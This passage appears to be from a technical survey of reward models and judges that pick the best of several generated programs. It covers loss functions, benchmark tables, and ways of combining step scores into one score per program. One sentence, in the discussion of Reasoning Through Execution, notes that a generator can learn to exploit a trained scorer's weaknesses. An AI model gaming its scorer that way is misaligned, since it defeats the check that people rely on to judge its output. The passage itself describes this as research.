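Suppose the better program scores 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability σ(1.5) is about 0.82 and the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability drops to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The loss is also about four and a half times as steep in the second case, so training changes the model most on the pairs it gets wrong. One pass over the data took 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

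Only the difference between the two scores in a pair affects the loss. Adding 100 to both leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning, and scores for different problems may not be comparable. Best-of-N selection is unaffected because it only compares candidates for the same problem. A system designed to reject all the candidates when none is good enough would need some other way to set the threshold.

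### Comparing scorers on the same task

Zeng and colleagues compared AceCodeRM, their 7-billion-parameter reward model, with three general-purpose reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard leaderboard. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 candidate programs per problem, and each reward model picked one. The table also includes two variants of AceCodeRM, one trained without the test filter and one with a different backbone (the language model from which training starts).

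| Scorer | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 68.9% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% | 40.9% |
| InternLM2-RM-8B | 57.9% | 55.5% | 54.0% | 15.1% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7% | 61.6% | 56.9% | 18.8% | 41.1% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 73.8% | 67.1% | 53.4% | 23.6% | 42.5% |
| AceCodeRM, Llama-3.1-8B backbone | 65.9% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 19.9% | 41.6% |
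| AceCodeRM-7B, no test filter | 73.8% | 65.9% | 61.4% | 25.1% | 45.2% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 77.4% | 70.7% | 64.3% | 26.1% | 47.7% |

Choosing programs with two of the three general-purpose reward models gave lower HumanEval scores than greedy decoding. InternLM2 may have done worse than a random pick. Zeng and colleagues report an average of 50.1% for individual samples in this comparison, but 61.7% for 64 samples from the same model elsewhere in the paper. They do not explain the difference.

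The Llama results suggest that the training pairs only partly explain AceCodeRM's lead. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, also built on Llama 3.1, averaged 41.1%, against 41.6% for AceCodeRM on the same backbone, and was slightly ahead on HumanEval. The large gain came with the switch to Qwen2.5-Coder, which according to Zeng and colleagues was pretrained on far more code. The switch probably changed the training pairs too, since they sampled the programs for each reward model from its own backbone. Even so, a developer who trains a code scorer on a general chat model should not expect the results AceCodeRM achieved with Qwen2.5-Coder.

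Filtering the tests raised the average by 2.5 points. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct generated the candidates, the filter still raised the average by one point, but the selected programs solved two fewer problems on HumanEval and five fewer on HumanEval+. That generator already solves nearly all of HumanEval, so most of its wrong candidates there may be the nearly correct programs that the training pairs leave out.

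Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Lineages Alive*, compared AceCodeRM-7B with the generator's own confidence. Their generators were diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The first, Dream-7B, generated one set of 16 candidates for each HumanEval problem. Selecting by confidence gave a correct program for 48.2% of problems, a majority vote on normalised text for 47.0%, and AceCodeRM-7B for 67.1%. The oracle score, the highest possible from those candidates, was 75.0%. With a second generator, LLaDA-1.5, confidence and voting both scored 41.5%, the reward model scored 56.1%, and the oracle score was 59.8%. Ahmadi and colleagues did not check whether AceCodeRM's training data overlapped with HumanEval.

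### Small models trained as judges

Unlike AceCodeRM, a judge learns to read one program and answer 1 for correct or 0 for wrong, and the probability of that answer serves as the score. Crupi and colleagues trained four such judges, with between half a billion and 4 billion parameters. Their benchmark combined Java translations of HumanEval and MBPP with the Java half of CoderEval, a set of functions from open-source projects. They removed 26 CoderEval tasks because an empty function or a bare return statement passed the tests. After other checks, 722 tasks remained, of which they used 504 for training and 145 for testing.

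Five small generators wrote ten programs each per task, and about 70% of the programs were wrong. A judge that labels every program incorrect would be right about 70% of the time, so Crupi and colleagues report Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement with the tests is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Without training, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B scored 0.35 and the other small models scored between 0 and 0.20. Adding a correct and an incorrect example to the prompt did not help. After training, the four judges scored between 0.45 and 0.57. RankEF scored 0.40, and GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model that was prompted but not trained for the task, scored 0.54. Training the judges to predict error messages as well, as RankEF does, brought no significant benefit.

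The best judge, based on Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, then chose among ten candidates from each generator:

| Generator | One sample | Most probable of 10 | RankEF | Trained judge | Larger model, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 32.6% | 33.6% | 36.6% | 44.7% | 42.9% (33B) |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 36.2% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 42.4% (8B) |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 36.1% | 39.7% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.7% (32B) |
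| Phi-4 mini | 20.0% | 22.1% | 33.1% | 40.6% | 31.6% (15B) |
| Gemma-3 4B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.0% | 47.2% | 54.3% (27B) |

With the judge, three of the small generators significantly beat the largest model in their own family, and DeepSeek Coder matched a model 25 times its size. Gemma gained least, apparently because it kept writing the same program. Adding a second or third judge made little difference. A small generator and a judge run on two graphics cards worth about $600, while the 27- to 33-billion-parameter models need one that costs about $17,500. But the small pair is usually slower. Writing and judging ten candidates took 19.7 seconds with Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, while writing one program took 6.7 seconds with the 32B model.

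These gains are probably larger than a new user would see. The judges were trained on tasks from the same three benchmarks and programs by the same five generators. All the models sampled at temperature 1.0, and the comparison has no greedy baseline. The judges also missed fairly basic errors. Two of the researchers read 223 wrong programs that the best judge had accepted and found that 60% contained an error in the algorithm and 11% lacked a check for null values.

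Kappa is also an imperfect measure of how well a judge can choose between programs. A judge can raise its kappa by recognising hard tasks and giving 0 to every program written for them, but this doesn't help it rank the candidates for a single task. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this problem because both programs in a pair are written for the same task.

### Reasoning before choosing

A judge or a reward model scores each candidate separately. With GenSelect, a language model reads all the candidates in one prompt, reasons about them at length and outputs the number of the best one. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to do this, rewarding it when it chose a correct candidate. They trained one version on mathematics and another on code. Each training prompt contained between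 2 and 16 candidates, of which at least one and at most half were correct.

The method worked much better for mathematics than for code. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B solved 45.4% of problems with a single attempt. Choosing among eight attempts with the mathematics selector raised this to 65.0%. A perfect selector would have reached 70.0%, so the gain was about 80% of the possible improvement. On LiveCodeBench, the code selector raised the score from 33.5% to 36.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 45.6%, so the gain was only about 28% of the possible improvement. With candidates from the stronger Qwen3-8B, the code selector added less than a point to a single-attempt score of 55.8%.

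Toshniwal and colleagues suggest two reasons. Unit tests are a noisier training signal than checking a mathematical answer, since a buggy program can pass a short list of tests and a correct one can fail because of formatting. Comparing programs also involves more factors: the algorithm, edge cases, running time and implementation details. The selector trained on mathematics did about as well on code as the one trained on code. Qwen3-8B, a larger judge without this training, did better than both with the same prompt, scoring 41.2% on the small model's candidates.

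*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) examined which parts of such training matter for code. Its verifiers, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, had to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. The programs, written in Python, C++ and Java, were solutions to contest problems. In the training lists, the wrong programs passed at most half of their tests. One test set had lists as easy as these, and another had harder lists, in which the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests. Random guessing would score about 32% on either set.

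The full recipe has three expensive ingredients: long written reasoning, fresh answers from the current version of the model throughout training, and learning from wrong choices as well as right ones. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed them one at a time:

| Training recipe | 1.5B, easy | 1.5B, hard | 14B, easy | 14B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe, up to 16,384 tokens | 49.6% | 40.7% | 88.0% | 66.8% |
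| Full recipe, up to 4,096 tokens | 42.7% | 36.3% | 73.2% | 54.6% |
| Without long reasoning, up to 4,096 tokens | 38.8% | 31.2% | 63.5% | 44.2% |
| Fixed dataset instead of fresh answers | 21.7% | 23.4% | 82.6% | 67.6% |
| Right choices only | 34.8% | 33.7% | 75.6% | 65.2% |

Fresh answers mattered most for the smallest model. It picked the correct program only about 1% of the time before training, and with a fixed dataset it ended up worse than random guessing. For the largest model, long reasoning mattered most, and a fixed dataset did as well as the full recipe on the hard lists while using roughly a fifth of the compute per training step. Running a verifier several times and taking a majority vote helped a little, but never enough to make up for a missing part of the recipe.

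The drop from easy to hard lists is the most relevant result for selection. The 14B verifier lost 21 points when the wrong programs were near misses, but only about 4 when stronger models had written the programs. A good generator's wrong candidates are often near misses, so a scorer's accuracy on badly broken programs can make it look more useful than it is.

### How well present reward models judge code

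Several newer alternatives to AceCodeRM existed by 2026. *CodeScaler* (2026) introduced a family of code reward models that can be used both to train a generator and to pick the highest-scoring candidate. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained another family and compared it with more than 50 existing models. Their benchmark has about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. In each pair, one program is better by one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. Many pairs are versions of a file from before and after a change on GitHub. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better program the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

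Most existing models were much better at judging correctness than at judging other qualities. AceCodeRM-7B chose the correct program 82% of the time, but did little better than guessing on speed (56%) and security (58%). Even on correctness, most models did worse on GitHub changes than on contest problems. They also largely failed to distinguish programs that pass all their tests from programs that pass most of them, although Paul and colleagues had only 37 such pairs.

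Models that write out a grade did badly. One 14-billion-parameter model of this type got 57% of the correctness pairs right, while an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that outputs a number directly got 87%. Paul and colleagues attribute this to written grades being too coarse, since two programs with the same grade cannot be ranked. GenSelect and Aletheia's verifiers avoid this problem by comparing the programs side by side.

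The Themis models did best on every criterion. On correctness, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 92% and the largest scored 94%. They had an advantage because the process that collected GitHub changes for the benchmark also collected much of their training data, though from different repositories and earlier dates. Each model also accepts an instruction naming the criteria to apply. Naming correctness alone gave slightly better results on correctness than listing all five criteria.

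Accuracy on pairs poorly predicted how well a reward model ranked a longer list. In a separate experiment, each reward model ranked 40 solutions per contest problem, all written by a mixture of open models. Paul and colleagues report Hits@10, which measures how well a reward model places fully correct programs in its top ten, and the correlation between its scores and the test results. The table gives their figures for Python beside the accuracy on correctness pairs.

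| Reward model | Correctness pairs | Hits@10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (general) | 87.7% | 29.3% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B (general) | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B (general) | 87.3% | 91.4% | 0.39 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5% | 35.5% | −0.01 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 22.3% | 0.34 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4% | 96.4% | 0.44 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8% | 96.3% | 0.44 |
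| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 97.4% | 0.50 |

The four models that score between 87% and 89% on pairs range from 29% to 96% on Hits@10. AceCodeRM-7B's scores did not correlate with the test results, which is hard to reconcile with the gain it brought on LiveCodeBench, another set of contest problems. The difference may be that the LiveCodeBench candidates all came from one generator while these came from several, but Paul and colleagues do not test this.

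These figures don't measure pass@1, because a model can rank a correct program in its top ten and still put a wrong one first. A correlation of 0.44 is weak enough that this could happen often. The experiment does suggest that *CodeScaler*'s 8-billion-parameter model ranks contest solutions as well as the Themis model of the same size, so training on speed, security and other criteria brings no visible benefit to someone who only wants correct code. It also suggests that general-purpose reward models have improved since the AceCoder comparison, because the newer Skywork model was not far behind the specialized models.

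There are still few code reward models that anyone can download. Ahmadi and colleagues looked for open ones suited to completing functions and, as of September 2026, listed four families. Three of them give a finished program a single score: AceCodeRM (7 and 32 billion parameters), CodeScaler (1.7 to 8 billion) and Themis (0.6 to 32 billion). AceCodeRM and CodeScaler have the MIT licence and Themis has Apache 2.0, both of which are permissive. The fourth family, CodePRM, scores a program step by step, but its developers have not declared a licence.

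## Turning step scores into one score per program

An outcome reward model gives each finished program one score, so best-of-N selection picks the program with the highest score. A process reward model gives a score after every step, so each program has a list of scores, and the lists differ in length. An aggregation function turns each list into one number. The choice of function can change which program is selected. The right choice depends on what the step scores mean, which depends on how the training labels were produced.

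### Labels from sampled completions

Tests can grade a finished program but not its first three lines. Human experts can label the steps of a solution by hand, but that is expensive. The usual substitute is to see how often a language model can finish the job from a given point:

1. A language model writes a program for a problem that has tests.
2. Software cuts the program off after step t.
3. The language model completes the program K times from there.
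4. The share of completions that pass all the tests becomes the label for step t.

In symbols, the label is

$$c_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(\text{completion } k \text{ passes all the tests}).$$

The function `largest` from the earlier example must return `None` for an empty list. Suppose a program starts with `s = sorted(xs)`, and five of eight completions from that line pass the tests. The line gets the label 5/8, or 0.625. If the program's own second line is `return s[-1] if s else None`, the program is finished and correct, so the second label is 1. If it is `return s[-1]`, the program crashes on an empty list, so the second label is 0. The last label is always the finished program's test result, 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure, which is also what an outcome reward model learns from.

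Wang and colleagues call this method model-induced process supervision (MiPS) in their 2024 paper on verifiers. It needs no human labels but a lot of computing. For MBPP, they treated each line as a step, sampled 32 programs for each of 384 training problems, and completed each unfinished program 32 times. Programs averaged seven lines, so that comes to more than two million completions.

The reward model then learns to predict the labels. It reads the program and outputs a probability p_t at the last token of each step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, use the cross-entropy loss, which for a program with T steps is

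$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c_t \log p_t + (1-c_t)\log(1-p_t)\big].$$

Each term of the loss is smallest when p_t equals c_t. Their labels are 0 or 1, but the loss also works with fractional labels such as 0.625. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) also uses 0 or 1, and labels a step 1 if any completion passes all the tests.

Labels for early steps are the noisiest. After one line, most of the program is missing, and the model that completes it can make a mistake anywhere, so a good first line can get a label near 0 on a hard problem. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this in mathematics, and found the opposite error too, where many wrong steps had labels above 0 because some completions reached the right answer anyway. Early labels also do little to distinguish one program from another. In the example above, the correct program and the buggy one have the same first line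 and therefore the same first label.

The labels also vary by chance. If the true success rate is 50%, a label based on 8 completions has a standard deviation of 0.18, and one based on 32 has a standard deviation of 0.09. Zhao and colleagues drew 128 completions per step for problems that the generator solved less than 10% of the time, and 32 for those it solved at least 90% of the time. They labelled a step as good if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it, so a step could lower the rate from 0.50 to 0.45 and still be labelled good, but not from 0.50 to 0.30.

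Current language models make many mistakes when asked whether each step is right, although asking them would take less work than running the program. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B judged the intermediate states of a running program correctly 64.8% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 72.6% of the time. Running the program always gives the true state, but it doesn't show whether the program did the right thing.

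### The aggregation functions

Suppose program A has three steps with scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and program B has six steps that all score 0.8. Six common functions split evenly on which program is better:

| Function | Formula | Program A | Program B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | $p_T$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| Maximum | $\max_t p_t$ | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
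| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.73 | 0.80 | B |
| Sum of log probabilities | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.97 | −1.34 | A |
| Sum of logits | $\sum_t \log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$ | 3.45 | 8.32 | B |

The two sums rank the programs differently because of length. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every extra step lowers the sum of log probabilities, however good the step is. If B had only four steps, its sum would be −0.89 and B would beat A. The fifth step, as good as the others, lowers B's sum to −1.12, which is below A's.

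A logit is positive when the score is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so every step that scores above 0.5 raises the sum of logits. A long program with decent scores can therefore beat a short one with excellent scores. B's sum exceeds A's once B has three steps.

This is awkward for code, because the number of lines in a program is partly a matter of style. A harmless extra line that scores 0.95 lowers the sum of log probabilities by 0.05 and raises the sum of logits by 2.94. Dividing by the number of steps removes this effect. The average log probability is −0.32 for A and −0.22 for B, so B scores higher once length no longer counts against it. The minimum and maximum still depend on length, but less directly, because more steps mean more chances of an unusually low or high score.

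### Step scores on MBPP

In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared ten aggregation functions using Google's PaLM 2 models. PaLM 2 is long out of date, but the experiment is a rare direct comparison of these functions on code. The verifier, a fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, was trained on programs from PaLM 2-S and then chose among programs from three generators. The table gives pass@1 on 500 MBPP problems. "All lines" and "last three lines" both refer to the sum of logits.

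| Generator | No verifier | Outcome verifier | Process verifier, all lines | Process verifier, last three lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 41.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| PaLM 2-L | 42.4% | 56.6% | 55.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.2% | 67.6% | 67.6% | 68.2% |

Nearly all of the gain came from having a verifier. For PaLM 2-S, the outcome verifier raised the score by 15 points. Scoring every line and adding up the logits lost 2.6 of those points, while dropping the early lines gave a gain of one point, or five problems, over the outcome verifier. That gain is uncertain because Wang and colleagues tried windows of one to five lines. Still, the pattern fits the noisy early labels, since accuracy on most of their datasets rose as they added a few steps from the end and fell once they included the early ones.

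Taking the maximum score over all lines avoided this problem without a window. Wang and colleagues found that early steps usually get lower scores and so rarely set the maximum, and that choosing programs by the maximum beat choosing them with the outcome verifier.

The process verifier also beat the outcome verifier when Wang and colleagues used only its score for the last line. Both verifiers had learned to predict the test result from the last line, and the outcome verifier had extra training programs to make up for having fewer labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on unfinished programs exposes the verifier to more varied text and helps it generalise. If so, a process reward model can be useful even when only its last score is used to choose a program.

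The minimum and the sum of log probabilities did worse than the outcome verifier but better than no verifier. Both had worked well in mathematics with human labels. Annotators there looked for the first wrong step, so every step of a correct solution was labeled 1 and every wrong solution had at least one 0. The minimum label therefore separates correct solutions from wrong ones perfectly. If each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are, the sum of log probabilities is the log of the probability that the whole solution is right.

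When a reward model is trained on completions, each step score instead estimates the chance that the finished program will work, given the program so far. Multiplying these scores therefore counts the same uncertainty several times. Low scores are also the least reliable, because a good start can get a low label if the model writing the completions is bad at finishing it, whereas a high label requires many completions to pass the tests.

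Suppose a correct program uses an unusual method that the completing model rarely finishes, and its three steps score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. A buggy program with a familiar method scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The buggy program ranks higher by the minimum (0.4 to 0.2) and by the sum of log probabilities (−2.30 to −2.35). Using the maximum or the sum of logits puts the correct program first.

An aggregation function that works for one process reward model may also fail for another trained on different labels. On grade-school mathematics, Wang and colleagues trained verifiers from three 7-billion-parameter models, once on the exact share of completions that were correct and once on labels that were 1 if any completion was correct. With exact shares, taking the maximum step score beat taking the minimum by 2.3 to 3.5 points. With the 0-or-1 labels, the minimum beat the maximum by 1.1 to 2.2 points, because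 rounding every share above 0 up to 1 makes the labels too generous and high scores misleading. Exact shares with the maximum gave the best result for all three models.

### What counts as a step in code

A mathematical solution usually moves forward line by line, but a line of code inside a loop depends on the lines around it and may make no sense until the loop is complete. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that splitting at line breaks therefore fits code especially badly, and suggests scoring at more than one scale, with small rewards for correct syntax in a line and larger ones for the logic of a block. Splitting by line can also take a lot of compute during training, because each line needs its own set of completions. The functions in MBPP have about seven lines, but a long program can have hundreds.

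*AdaptiveStep* splits the text into steps where the generator's confidence drops, on the reasoning that these are its real decision points. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) covers software agents that work on whole repositories. It treats each of the agent's actions as a step and trains a reward model to choose among possible next actions. Ahmadi and colleagues ruled this model out in their search for open code reward models because it has no declared licence and scores an agent's actions, not the steps of a function.

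### Functions as steps

*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function in a program as a step. Language models often put everything into one function, so *FunPRM* prompts the generator to divide the work among several functions. The main function comes first and outlines the strategy, helper functions follow, and each begins with a docstring. For the median of two sorted arrays, for example, the main function runs a binary search, one helper looks up the values at a split point, and another checks whether the split is correct.

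The reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, takes the problem and the program up to the end of a function, then outputs "+" or "−". The step score is the probability of "+" divided by the combined probability of the two outputs. The program's score is the mean of its step scores.

The mean doesn't favour programs just for having more or fewer functions, but it can hide a single bad function. Suppose a program has five functions, of which the first four score 0.9 and the last, which is broken, scores 0.1. Its mean is 0.74, which beats a program with a single function that scores 0.7. Ranking by the last score or the minimum would put the broken program below the other.

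FunPRM's training labels come from completions, and Zhang and colleagues try to correct the noise in them. They treat the label of each unfinished program as a number that training can adjust, using finished programs as a check because the tests grade those reliably. Let w be the reward model's parameters and a the adjustments, with the adjusted labels kept between 0 and 1. The procedure first takes one training step on the unfinished programs:

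$$w'(a) = w - \eta\, \nabla_{w} E_{\text{unfinished}}(w, a),$$

where E is the model's prediction error, measured here against the adjusted labels, and η is the size of the step. It then measures how well the updated model predicts the test results of the finished programs, and changes the adjustments to reduce that error:

$$\min_{a}\; E_{\text{finished}}\big(w'(a)\big).$$

The procedure raises an unfinished program's label if a higher label would have made the model better at judging finished programs. This makes the labels better for training, but it doesn't guarantee that each one moves closer to the true chance of success.

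Zhang and colleagues tested FunPRM with eight candidates per problem. They compared it with an outcome model that was trained from the same Qwen model and on the same problems as FunPRM, but only on finished programs. They also compared it with Skywork-PRM, an existing process reward model that treats each line as a step. The table covers 454 LiveCodeBench problems and 340 BigCodeBench problems, none of which were in the training data.

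| Benchmark and generator | Generator alone | Outcome model | Skywork-PRM | FunPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 33.1% | 35.4% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 28.4% | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 46.3% | 46.8% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
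| BigCodeBench, GPT-4o-mini | 41.8% | 40.6% | 42.1% | 43.8% |
| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 40.9% | 40.6% | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 36.3% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 39.7% |

FunPRM had the highest score in every row, and that consistency is better evidence than the size of any one lead. It beat the generator alone by 1.7 to 3.9 points and the outcome model by 0.7 to 4.2 points. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, because asking for separate functions changes the programs themselves as well as how the reward model scores them. Zhang and colleagues do not report the generators' scores with that prompt and no selection.

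A test with a much stronger generator, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting, used only the 131 LiveCodeBench problems published since February 2025. The generator alone scored 77.1%. Selecting with Skywork-PRM raised the score to 78.1%, with the outcome model to 79.4%, and with FunPRM to 80.9%, which is two more problems solved than with the outcome model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FunPRM on the same 131 problems with one part removed at a time. It scored 80.1% without the function prompt and 80.2% without the label correction. Both scores mean 105 solved problems, one fewer than the full system, which is too small a difference to show that either part helps. Without the function prompt, FunPRM is in effect an outcome reward model that outputs "+" or "−". This version still solved one more problem than the outcome model in the main comparison, which produces its score with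 a classification layer. Half of FunPRM's two-problem lead may therefore not come from scoring steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested FunPRM on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ without further training, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the generator. FunPRM improved pass@1 on both benchmarks, although they report the gains only in a chart. Solutions to these problems usually consist of one function. When they do, FunPRM has only one step to score, so all six aggregation functions rank the candidates in the same order and the process reward model acts as an outcome reward model. An improvement on HumanEval+ is therefore weak evidence that scoring individual steps helps.

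### Step scores that need the finished program

A step can also be a thought that comes before the code. In *CodePRM*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025) had a generator write a chain of ideas in plain language and then a program based on them. They first trained a process reward model the standard way for mathematics, with 0-or-1 labels and only the problem and the thoughts as input. On APPS, a set of programming problems at three difficulty levels, choosing candidates with this model worked no better than assigning the rewards at random.

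Li and colleagues think this is because a plan for a program is abstract. In mathematics, a step often contains part of the calculation, so an error is visible in the text. But a plan to use a hash table may be fine even if the program based on it has a bug.

CodePRM therefore also reads the finished code and the results of running it on the problem's public tests. Its label for a thought is the average share of hidden tests passed by the programs that followed from it. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator and up to 16 candidates, Li and colleagues report these pass@1 scores on 100 problems per level:

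| Selector | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o-mini alone) | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 37% | 37% | 21% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38% | 35% | 17% |
| CodePRM-7B | 54% | 52% | 23% |

CodePRM receives each program's public test results, which the other two reward models don't. That alone could explain much of its lead. General language models also became better at judging when Li and colleagues gave them the code and the test results, but they still did worse than CodePRM, so its special training seems to help. The finding about random choice applies only to thoughts, not to lines of code, and the failed model differed from CodePRM in its labels as well as its input.

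Zhang and colleagues object that CodePRM is not really a process reward model, because it needs results from running a whole program and so cannot score a partial one. This matters for a system designed to abandon bad programs halfway through. It doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, where every candidate is complete, but having to run each candidate loses one of the main advantages of a reward model, which is that it can score programs without running them.

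*Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) questions whether code needs a separately trained process reward model. Step labels are expensive, a trained scorer can accept invalid steps, and a generator can learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Their system runs each attempt, has the generator criticise its own work using the results, and combines the critique's score with the measured results to decide which attempts to develop further.

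### Process models trained on mathematics

Most public process reward models are for mathematics, so Chen and colleagues tested whether such models can judge code. They trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on programming problems, both from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each then chose among eight candidates from two Qwen coding models, and among four from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview.

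| Generator and selector | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one sample | 81.1% | 72.2% | 14.2% | 49.0% |
| … mathematics-trained | 86.0% | 77.3% | 22.6% | 54.2% |
| … code-trained | 84.2% | 78.6% | 18.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one sample | 82.9% | 77.0% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| … mathematics-trained | 91.5% | 78.8% | 30.3% | 60.1% |
| … code-trained | 89.0% | 78.4% | 29.7% | 60.1% |
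| QwQ-32B-Preview, one sample | 84.8% | 70.9% | 36.1% | 54.3% |
| … mathematics-trained | 89.6% | 76.2% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| … code-trained | 86.0% | 79.6% | 41.9% | 53.1% |

The mathematics-trained model did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, the code-trained one in two, and they tied in the other two. On HumanEval+ the mathematics-trained model led with all three generators, though by only three problems with the 7B generator. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill at judging mathematical steps carries over to code. They suggest that both kinds of task benefit from similar patterns of reasoning, such as stopping to reconsider.

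Differences in label quality could also explain the result. The mathematics data drew on a large set with human labels, and Chen and colleagues kept only the steps where several language models agreed on where the error was. For the code data, they had a language model write the reasoning and the programs and then label the steps. A code-trained model with equally good labels might have come out ahead.

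The size of the reward model probably matters too. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B, the small mathematics model in Li and colleagues' comparison, raised GPT-4o-mini's score by only two points on introductory problems. Chen and colleagues' reward models had 72 billion parameters, ten times as many as the smallest generator, so their gains took a lot of computing.

Ahmadi and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model on HumanEval and MBPP to score unfinished programs and choose which ones to continue. They kept these results apart from their main comparison because nobody had validated the model for Python. The experiment compared two ways of managing the pool of unfinished programs with the same reward model, so it does not establish how well a mathematics model scores code.

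### Using step scores during generation

The earliest of these experiments on HumanEval, *Let's Reward Step by Step* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), used a process reward model to guide the generator line by line. The generator proposes a line, and the reward model labels it positive, neutral or negative. If the line is positive, the system keeps it. Otherwise the generator proposes another, up to a set limit, and if all the proposals are negative, the system goes back a step. This method produces a single program instead of selecting among finished ones, so there is no list of scores to aggregate.

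Ma and colleagues made their labels from MBPP reference solutions, without sampling completions. They marked each line of a solution as positive. Software then made one small change at a time, such as turning an addition into a division, and ran the tests. They labeled a changed line negative if the program failed and neutral if it still passed. This method takes little compute and gives precise labels, but it trains the reward model to detect swapped operators and wrong slices more than mistakes in the algorithm.

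The search raised Code Llama Python 13B from 41.5% to 44.5% on HumanEval, and the 7B version from 36.6% to 41.5%. The baseline programs were sampled at temperature 0.2. The greedy scores published with Code Llama were higher, at 43.3% for the 13B model and 38.4% for the 7B. Compared with its published score, the 13B model gained 1.2 points, or two problems.

Ma and colleagues also tested the reward model on finished programs. They drew 100 samples per HumanEval problem from another model, StarCoder, and threw out every program with a line the reward model labeled negative. This works like scoring a program by its lowest step score, since one bad line is enough to reject it. The share of correct programs rose from 30.1% to 36.7%. The second figure is the accuracy of all the surviving samples, not pass@1 for one chosen program. The increase could have come simply from more of the samples for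 easy problems surviving.

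## What reward-based selection does to pass@1 on HumanEval

Zeng and colleagues sampled 64 candidates per problem from each of three generators at temperature 1.0, then used AceCodeRM to choose among them. The table gives the results for reward models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark and generator | Greedy | Average | Selected, 7B | Selected, 32B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
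| HumanEval, Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 37.1% | 71.3% | 75.0% | 87.2% |
| HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% | 85.4% | 93.9% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 91.5% | 86.0% | 90.9% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| HumanEval+, Mistral-7B | 31.1% | 30.8% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| HumanEval+, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% | 54.9% | 74.4% | 79.3% | 90.2% |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.0% | 80.1% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 95.7% |

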